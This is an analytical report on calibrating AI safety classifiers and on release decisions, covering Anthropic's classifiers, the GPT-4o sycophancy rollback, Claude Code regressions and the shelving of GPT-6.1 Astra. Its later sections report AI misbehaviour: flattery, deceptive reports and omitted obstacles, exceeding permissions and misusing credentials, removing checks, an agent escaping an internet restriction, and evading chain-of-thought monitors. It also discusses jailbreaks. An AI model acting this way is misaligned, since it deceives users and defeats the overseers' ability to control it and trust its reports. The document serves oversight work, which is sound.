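Suppose a chat service handles 10 million harmless exchanges a day, each consisting of a user's message and the model's answer. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.38% blocks 38,000 of them, and one with a rate of 0.1% blocks 10,000. The team can reduce the rate from 0.38% to 0.1% by raising the threshold, the score at which the classifier blocks an exchange, but the classifier will then let through any harmful exchange that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

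Suppose another 1,000 exchanges a day are harmful, and the classifier currently catches 95% of them. The table compares a higher threshold with a better classifier.

| | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges missed | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 38,000 | 950 | 50 | 38,950 |
| Higher threshold | 10,000 | 600 | 400 | 10,600 |
| Better classifier | 10,000 | 970 | 30 | 10,970 |

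Blocks fall by about 72% with the better classifier and 73% with the higher threshold, so a team can't tell the two outcomes apart without measuring the miss rate. The better classifier lets through 40% less harm than before, while the higher threshold lets through eight times as much.

Computing cost also limits the choice. A larger classifier usually makes fewer mistakes, but the company has to run it on every exchange. It can save money with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and escalates suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs a third as much to run and escalates 10% of the traffic, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. Escalating less traffic saves more money, but the cascade will also miss more harmful exchanges, because the expensive classifier checks only what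 the cheap one escalates.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers set the thresholds for a pair of classifiers, one for users' messages and one for the model's answers. They tried many combinations and kept the one that blocked the most attacks in a test set while staying within three limits on false positives, the guardrail metric here. On WildChat, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate in longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points, and the rate on single messages could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, they could raise the rate by at most 5 points.

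### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field.

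The first prototype classifier covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues set it to favour security, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. They then described harmless content in much more detail, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training examples more. The improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also stopped more of the attacks that people had tried on the prototype, but nobody had designed those attacks to defeat the improved version, so the comparison may overstate its robustness.

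The best-known figures from 2025 are for a third version, which covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%, and cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The drop from 1.74% to 0.38 points is partly due to the narrower scope, because a classifier with fewer forbidden topics has less to block.

The attack tests also didn't predict what determined people could do. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, describes a public challenge to defeat the system. The 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours trying. After five days without a complete success, four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

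*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then rebuilt the system in three steps. It first replaced the separate classifiers for users' messages and answers with a single classifier that reads both together. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation. Anthropic then built a cascade like the one described above, in which the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the second. Finally, it replaced that first classifier with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot itself computes while it writes. Because those numbers already exist, the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score for an exchange is suspicious, a second classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

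| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Refusals on production traffic | Refusals per 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| One classifier for both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

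Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot, the clearest improvement in the series. Not all of the saving comes from the design, because an updated classifier and faster software alone had already cut the second stage's computation to a third of its earlier level.

### How Anthropic measured refusals

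Anthropic compares two different measures when it describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. For the 0.38%, Sharma and colleagues sampled 5,000 conversations from users on free and Pro accounts and counted how many more the model refused with the classifiers than without them. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the final system flagged between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. A conversation can contain many queries, each with its own chance of a refusal, so a rate per conversation will normally be higher than a rate per query. The two systems' classifiers also covered different topics and guarded different models.

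Cunningham and colleagues report that their last-generation system refused 0.073% of production queries and their final system refused 0.05%, a drop of about 32%. But the final system refused about 1,200 to 1,400 more queries in every 10 million than the two versions before it. The final system's rate comes from the December run, while the others come from the first week after each system's deployment, so changes in traffic may explain some of the differences.

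Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The actual false-positive rate depends on how many of the flags were correct. If 100 of every million queries were harmful and the system flagged 90 of them, the other 410 of its 500 flags would be mistakes, and the false-positive rate would be about 0.041%.

The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. Anthropic noted that the rise wasn't statistically significant, but as in A/B tests, a non-significant result is weak evidence that a change is harmless. A filter can only add refusals, so if the guarded and unguarded models received the same conversations, the classifiers probably caused most of the 19. Finding 19 cases in a sample of 5,000 is consistent with a true rate between about 0.23% and 0.59%.

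A threshold also may not produce the same refusal rate on live traffic as on test data. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. If Anthropic kept those thresholds in production, one system refused 0.073% of live traffic and the other 0.038%, both lower than the rate on WildChat. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate on new kinds of harmless traffic "calibration transfer", and warns that a detector tuned on tidy test prompts may behave very differently with real users.

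The average false-positive rate can also be low while the rate for scientists is high. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. If chemists send 1% of 10 million queries and account for half of the 5,000 refusals, the system refuses 2.5% of their queries.

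Nobody has published a miss rate for these systems on live traffic. The nearest substitute is the number of serious weaknesses that paid testers found, but they found too few to rank the versions reliably. They found 13 in about 695,000 queries against the last-generation system and 1 in about 198,000 against the final one. Testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one weakness in the final system if it were as weak as the last generation, and about a 48% chance if it were only as strong as the cascade. Anthropic also changed the test questions and the testers' payments from one system to the next, which makes the results harder to compare. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

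### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a biology classifier deliberately set to block almost everything in the field. When the classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

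Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. To make it, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Its post gives no miss rate for the old version or the new one. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally fires on dangerous requests, but that description would fit a catch rate of either 99% or 97%, and at 97% the classifier would miss three times as many.

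The 85% figure is a test result and doesn't measure what users experienced after the change. By September, however, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) was reporting it as a forecast that medical and biology questions "will have 85% fewer interventions".

Much of the fall is probably a real gain, because a classifier that blocks almost all of biology blocks many harmless requests. But Anthropic made several changes at once, and the 85% figure doesn't show how much each contributed. The new constitution allows more, which changes the definition of what should be blocked. Retraining made the classifier better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could also serve harmful ends. Anthropic also narrowed its safety margin, which has the same effect as raising a threshold. Better discrimination can reduce both wrongly blocked requests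 and missed harm, while a narrower margin normally lets more harm through.

When a policy and a classifier change together, a drop in false positives can reflect both changes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes this partly to a new policy that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. In a hypothetical example, the old classifier blocks 1,000 stored requests, of which 700 are harmless under the old policy. The new policy also permits 250 of the other 300, so the old classifier made 950 mistakes by the new standard. If the new classifier makes 380 mistakes, that is 60% fewer than 950 but only 46% fewer than the 700 counted under the old policy. Publishing both comparisons would separate the effect of the new policy from the effect of the new classifier.

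### The re-tuning loop

Companies arrange the work differently, but a careful update has roughly these steps:

1. Sample recent exchanges, including ones the classifier let through.
2. Have people label them under the current policy.
3. Move the threshold, or retrain the classifier if a new threshold isn't enough.
4. Run the new version in shadow, so that it scores live traffic and records its decisions while the old version still makes them.
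5. Compare the two versions on a fixed set of exchanges and on a fresh one.
6. Release the new version, to a random share of users first if possible.
7. Keep the old version ready, and agree in advance what would bring it back.

A team that re-tunes a classifier in response to complaints will tend to loosen it, because people complain when it blocks a harmless question but hardly anyone complains when it lets a harmful one through. Small increases in the miss rate can add up over many updates. To catch them, the team has to label a sample of the exchanges that the classifier passed. This is expensive because so few of those exchanges are harmful that the sample must be large.

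In the third step, a new threshold is enough if the classifier still scores harmful exchanges higher than harmless ones. If a new kind of harmful request scores lower than ordinary homework questions, no threshold will separate them. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the decision as a choice between doing nothing, recalibrating the scores, retraining the classifier, and both recalibrating and retraining. It assumes that, for classifiers in general, retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. A safety team would have to substitute its own costs, including those of new labels.

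Sometimes a change to the chatbot forces the decision. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines safety classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Shifting these numbers by only 1% to 2% made the classifiers fail abruptly. The shifts were artificial, but the paper's advice to retrain such classifiers with every model update is sensible. It would apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads the internal numbers of one particular model. This dependence also complicates the last step of the loop, because a team can't restore an old probe without also restoring its model.

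A shadow run tests both versions on the same traffic, so a difference between their results can't be due to differences in users. Anthropic's December figures came from such a run, which also showed that the probe would send about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. But a shadow run can't show how people would react to the new version's refusals, for instance by rewording the question several times. And if the old version cuts off an answer halfway, the new one can't be tested on the rest.

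Comparing a classifier's new version with the old one requires a fixed test set, because only unchanged items can show whether the new version has lost an ability the old one had. It also requires a fresh set, because repeated use of a fixed set leads to overfitting. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this overfitting in automated tests and recommend regular attacks by human testers as well. They chose some of the weights for combining two classifiers on the same test set they used to report the results. This probably mattered little, since equal weights did almost as well for the combination they adopted.

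Teams also have to test the complete product. During the 2025 attack tests, one report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked. The fault was in the software, which showed users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A team that wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% can take 10,000 harmless exchanges, rank them by score and set the threshold so that the classifier blocks the top 10. But a different sample would have given a different threshold. The true false-positive rate at the chosen threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%, or about 5,000 to 17,000 harmless exchanges blocked a day in the opening example.

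Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study ways to choose a single threshold that allow for this uncertainty. Their monitor receives a safety score after each word, reasoning step or reply, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold λ. Low scores mean danger here, so a higher λ produces more alarms. If ε is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, the simpler method picks the largest λ for which

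n/(n + 1) × (false-alarm rate in the sample) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe conversations in the labelled sample. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1%, this allows 9 false alarms in the sample instead of 10. With fewer than 999 safe conversations, no threshold can satisfy the formula at that rate, however well the classifier works.

The simpler method keeps the false-alarm rate below ε only on average over many possible samples, so a team with an unlucky sample may exceed ε. The stricter method requires an upper confidence limit for the false-alarm rate to stay below ε. At 95% confidence, it allows only 3 false alarms in the same example. With the stricter threshold, the monitor flags fewer harmless requests but misses more harm.

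Schirmer and colleagues compared both methods with e-valuators, more complex monitors that use e-processes. They tested them on mathematical solutions by two language models, on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, and on single harmful or harmless exchanges. The simple thresholds kept false alarms within the chosen limits. E-valuators found more of the wrong mathematical solutions, but later than the simple thresholds, which caught them about halfway through. An e-valuator also detected the most failures in the conversations, but the simple thresholds detected the most in the single exchanges.

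The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. On the single exchanges, where the detector had been trained for this task, the monitors found nearly all the harmful answers. In the conversations, where they relied on a general safety classifier called Llama Guard, they always found less than 80% of them. In another test on mathematics, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a specialised scoring model detected more than 90% of the wrong solutions. The language model's own confidence in its words, which takes no extra work to obtain, detected about half.

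The limits in these experiments were far too loose for a chat service. In the test of the model's own confidence, ε ranged from 5% to 50%, and even 5% would mean 500,000 blocked exchanges a day in the opening example. The guarantee also holds only while live traffic resembles the labelled sample. When users start asking different questions, the team needs a way to detect the change and has to calibrate again.

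*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor, which compared the latest scores with older ones. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes that Leong introduced. Most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones, a much larger shift than a team would normally see. On mixed production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

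### Measuring the difference between versions

When the new version is ready, the team needs to know how its decisions differ from those of the old one. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of AI products, propose a simple statistic:

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

The outcomes are types of action, such as answering, declining, escalating to a person or authorising a payment. The team estimates D on a fixed regression set of stored requests. Abbas and colleagues recommend also testing each update on a fresh set.

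Suppose the old and new versions of a classifier each block 100 of the same 100,000 stored requests, but only 40 requests are blocked by both. The block rate hasn't changed, but the new version has released 60 requests and blocked 60 others, so D, the share of requests on which the versions disagree, is 0.12%. People can read those 120 requests in an afternoon and decide which version was right about each. If 55 of the 60 newly released requests are harmless and 50 of the 60 newly blocked ones are harmful, the update has improved both error rates. This review can't measure the miss rate, because harmful requests that both versions let through aren't among the 120.

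As Abbas and colleagues point out, the statistic can't detect a change in what an answer contains if the type of outcome stays the same. Suppose both versions of a product answer a question about household chemicals, but the new answer includes a dangerous instruction. The outcome is "answer" both times, so the request adds nothing to D. D also stays at zero if a company replaces the model behind a fallback, even though users sent to the fallback now get answers from a different model. In June, Anthropic announced that it would send some of Fable 5's blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and by August the fallback for biology was the newer Opus 5.

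Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the content of answers as well. Their conceptual paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how large D usually is in a healthy update. A team could find out by running the same version twice, since a system with random variation will sometimes give different results on the same inputs.

### A maintenance loop tested on simulated drift

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, automate much of the re-tuning loop for teams that use a ready-made classifier and don't want to retrain it. They add two small probes that read the unchanged classifier's internal numbers. One probe estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe". If that probability is above one half, the system reverses the verdict. Separate probes make sense because a wrong "safe" is always a miss and a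 wrong "unsafe" is always a false positive. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes agreed with the team's policy more often than a shared probe did.

The system improved agreement with the policy for all three classifiers on both datasets, and caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. In three of the six classifier-dataset combinations, it also blocked more harmless content. The largest rise in agreement was for a classifier called Beaver, but its false positive rate also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-5-Nano judged what was correct, though human labels mostly gave results in the same direction.

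The same probes provide an alarm that needs no labels. If their estimates suggest that more verdicts are wrong than usual, the system triggers an audit, in which people or a judge label 300 recent items. The system refits the probes on these items and tests them on another 300. The new probes pass if, compared with before the drift, the share of harmful content they catch has fallen by at most 5 percentage points and the share of harmless content they wrongly block has risen by at most 5. If they fail, the system adds another 300 labels and tries again, for up to four rounds. If they still fail, it recommends retraining the classifier itself.

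Sandoval and Topcu tried this on 100 episodes in which a new category of mostly harmful content entered the traffic of a Llama Guard classifier. The loop passed its own test in 79 episodes, usually using 600 labels. When it could use all the labels available in the dataset, it passed in 87. They carried out the final remedy, retraining the classifier, only once. Retraining alone caused too many false positives in four of five attempts, but a retrained classifier with new probes met the standard in all five.

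New probes could pass without being better than the old ones. They caught more harm in only 44 of the 79 episodes, and the median gain over all 79 was 1.4 percentage points, less than the uncertainty of a 300-item test. The label counts also imply that all four rounds used the same 300 test items, so later rounds had extra chances to pass by luck. If a team made each repaired version the standard for the next repair, it could lose 5 points every time.

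In a separate detection test, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs with a change and in 14 of the 90 runs without one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, but raised no false alarms. The main advantage of the probes is therefore that a team can repair them with little effort, rather than better drift detection.

All of this drift was simulated. Sandoval and Topcu withheld existing dataset categories from the probes' training, then mixed them into the traffic one at a time. The share of new content rose steadily towards 30%, and the median alarm came at 11.5%, after roughly 400 items from the new category had arrived. For the chat service with 10 million exchanges a day, 11.5% would be more than a million exchanges daily. A real campaign against such a service might never exceed one exchange in 10,000, and the experiment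 doesn't show whether the monitor would detect it.

When several new categories arrived in succession, the monitor could become less sensitive to them, because after each repair the system added the new category to its baseline for normal traffic. In the longest sequence, attack material eventually made up more than half of that baseline. In two of the five sequences, the last new category never set off an alarm, so nobody labelled anything and the team couldn't have known whether the classifier was still working. Having people label a small random sample every week, whether or not there has been an alarm, would give the team at least some evidence.

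## Releases that the metrics did and did not stop

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through OpenAI's release tests.

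The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in reinforcement learning.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, and the users in it seemed to like the new model. Such tests typically measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. No release test tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional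 reliance.

Users' ratings were therefore used twice, as a reward in training and as evidence in the A/B test. Suppose users approve of 80% of frank answers and 90% of flattering ones. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 40%, overall approval rises from 81% to 84%. The A/B test would show the increase in flattery as an improvement, and adding users would only make that result more certain. A direct test for flattery could be small. In this example, someone who read 50 answers from each version would expect to find about 5 flattering ones from the old model and 20 from the new one.

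Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and released the model because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, they could clearly see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

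OpenAI knows these dates, test results and decisions first-hand, but it is much less sure why the model became sycophantic and calls its explanation an "early assessment". It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

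Neither account reports an experiment that retrained the model with one change left out, which is how OpenAI could measure what each change contributed. Experiments with simulated users by Williams, Carroll and colleagues make the explanation plausible. But Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open model families was present before preference training, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

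OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. For some releases, it planned an extra phase in which volunteers try the model first.

The earlier account gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and proposes giving long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That may help, since people can tire of flattery. But long-term satisfaction still measures what users like, so a model that flatters only the people who never tire of it could score well.

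### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which the Claude model edits files and runs commands. In spring 2026 Anthropic was trying to make it faster, cheaper to run and less wordy, so the quality of its work was in effect the guardrail metric. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that lowered that quality for some users.

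On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so it restored high effort as the default on April 7.

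Here the metrics did show a loss, and Anthropic accepted it in return for speed. It misjudged the margin, meaning how large a loss users would accept. No benchmark of coding ability could have corrected this, because the right margin depends on how much people mind waiting.

On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude's earlier reasoning, including why it made each edit, normally stays in the conversation. A cache, or temporary store, makes this history cheaper to reread, but the cache discards it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic therefore meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but increasingly without a record of why it had chosen its actions, and it repeated itself and chose odd tools.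 The deletions also kept the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10, which was 15 days after it began.

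Anthropic made the last change on April 16, alongside the new model Opus 4.7, which was rather verbose. It added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

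### How a 3% loss escapes a test

Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation or the uncertainty of the result. Suppose the model solves 70% of the tasks in a benchmark and the new prompt lowers this to 67%. If each prompt gets its own random set of tasks, the team needs about 2,900 tasks per prompt to detect the drop with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If both prompts run on the same tasks and the outcome differs on only 10% of them, about 700 tasks are enough. With 200 shared tasks, the test would miss the drop more than 60% of the time.

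A broader suite of evaluations can catch harm from a length limit that may affect only certain kinds of work. But the more evaluations a team runs, the more likely it is that at least one score will drop by chance. Anthropic reported the one that dropped. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both models ran the same evaluation, so a peculiarity of its tasks could have affected both.

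### How the three changes blurred the signal

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. At first, it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its employees' use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

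An example with real dates but invented rates shows why this is confusing. Suppose users normally complain about 20 of every 1,000 sessions. The lower effort setting affects 60% of sessions and adds 5 complaints per 1,000 of those sessions. The caching bug affects only the 10% of sessions that users resume after a long break, but adds 30 per 1,000 of them. The length limit affects every session and adds 3 per 1,000. Each change raises the overall rate by 3 complaints per 1,000 sessions.

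| Period in 2026 | Changes in effect | Complaints per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | None | 20 |
| March 4 to 25 | Lower effort | 23 |
| March 26 to April 6 | Lower effort and caching bug | 26 |
| April 7 to 9 | Caching bug | 23 |
| April 10 to 15 | None | 20 |
| April 16 to 19 | Length limit | 23 |

The complaint rate is 23 in three separate periods, each with a different cause. When the team restores the old effort setting on April 7, complaints fall only halfway back to normal, and an engineer could reasonably conclude that the fix had only partly worked. If the rate normally varies between 17 and 23, only the twelve days of overlap stand out.

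The bug would be obvious in a chart of only resumed sessions, where complaints more than double on March 26. But a team wouldn't think to draw that chart unless it already suspected idle sessions. Anthropic credits that suspicion to users who sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

Anthropic responded by having more employees use the exact version customers have. For every change to the Claude Code system prompt, it will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model and continue to test individual lines. It will also gradually roll out any change that could make the model less intelligent, with a "soak period" for problems to emerge before the change goes further.

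Engineers can also use gradual rollouts to separate the effects of overlapping changes if the company assigns users to each change at random and independently. They can then compare users with and without the shorter reasoning in the same week, and the caching bug will affect both groups about equally.

Anthropic also tried its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. When given the other code needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. Because this test covered only one bug, which was already known, we can't infer much from it about how many such bugs the reviewer would find in ordinary work or how many false warnings it would give.

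### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved the release.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the tests, which found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. But it had improved on "laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's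 head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

In a typical guardrail decision like this one, the team improves one quality and has to check what happened to the others. Here, persistence and exceeding permissions may well be connected, since a model that keeps trying to finish a task is more likely to exceed its permissions when they block the task than one that gives up easily.

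Most of the detail comes from the *Journal*'s report, so the articles that repeat it amount to one source. None of them gives a score, the number of test cases or the limit the model failed to meet. OpenAI confirmed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which names GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back to allow more time to meet the company's safety standards. It is less clear whether a score crossed a limit OpenAI had set in advance or people reviewed all the results and decided they weren't good enough.

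After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in production, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Even a few violations by a successor to Astra would therefore stand out. But if the test had 100 cases, for instance, zero failures would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

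OpenAI's own testers found the problems, and the model didn't reach the public. The press accounts don't say how long the testing took.

The shelving was separate from OpenAI's decision the same month to pause much of the work on its most capable models. That pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. According to Mint, the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident isn't evidence about that model's behaviour. It may still have influenced the decision to shelve the model. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny that week, and nobody outside the company can know whether the same test results would have stopped a release in a quieter month.

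### After the shelving

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to find the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI didn't hold back every 6.1 model. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users.

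OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. By then it had also resumed training its most capable systems, with their internet access cut off, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", where a model conceals or misrepresents what kept it from finishing a task. According to the card's summary, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, these two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work.

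This resembles one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which communicated poorly about the work it had done. OpenAI therefore released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra on a related measure. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, the decline may have been much smaller this time, or leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action. But without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether the released model had improved enough to meet the standard or OpenAI had lowered it.

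The tests may also have become less informative. According to passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors. He concludes that a similar score now means OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how someone would grade them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This complicates the argument, because it shows that recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Models with higher test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking them. The finding concerns only respect for warnings, and a model might react differently to a test about admitting failure.

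OpenAI's planned fix also risks training on the metric, so a convincing retest would use situations that the people who designed the training hadn't seen.

### When more data would have helped

A larger version of the existing tests might have caught Claude Code's length limit, but not the other faults in these releases. Catching the caching bug required a test that leaves a session idle for more than an hour, so adding more tests of fresh sessions would not have helped. Catching the fault in the GPT-4o update required a metric that OpenAI didn't have.

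User feedback was accurate about Claude Code but misleading about GPT-4o, probably because of what users can see. A programmer notices when the program loses track of what it was doing, but a person who gets undeserved praise may simply enjoy it. The failures of GPT-6.1 Astra are even harder for users to notice, because someone who reads a false report of completed work may have no reason to doubt it. Catching these failures requires testers who know what the model did without relying on its report.

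Companies often create a needed metric only after the damage is done. OpenAI added sycophancy tests after it withdrew the GPT-4o update, and built its test of authorised scope after the Hugging Face attack. It now also tries to find failures earlier by using AI agents as auditors. OpenAI gives these agents a lot of computing power to vary tasks and environments, watch how a model reacts and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, staff validate the finding and build a new test from it.

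An auditing agent can only report behaviour that it recognises as a fault. If someone in 2025 had told one to look for help with weapons or fraud, it could have read thousands of flattering answers without flagging any. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy at the time, so checking that each principle had at least one release test would have revealed, with much less work, that sycophancy had none.

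### Expert judgement as a release condition

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave expert testers' impressions more power to stop a launch. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the testers should have had a veto before then, because it doesn't include how often they had felt that a model was slightly off when it later turned out to be fine.

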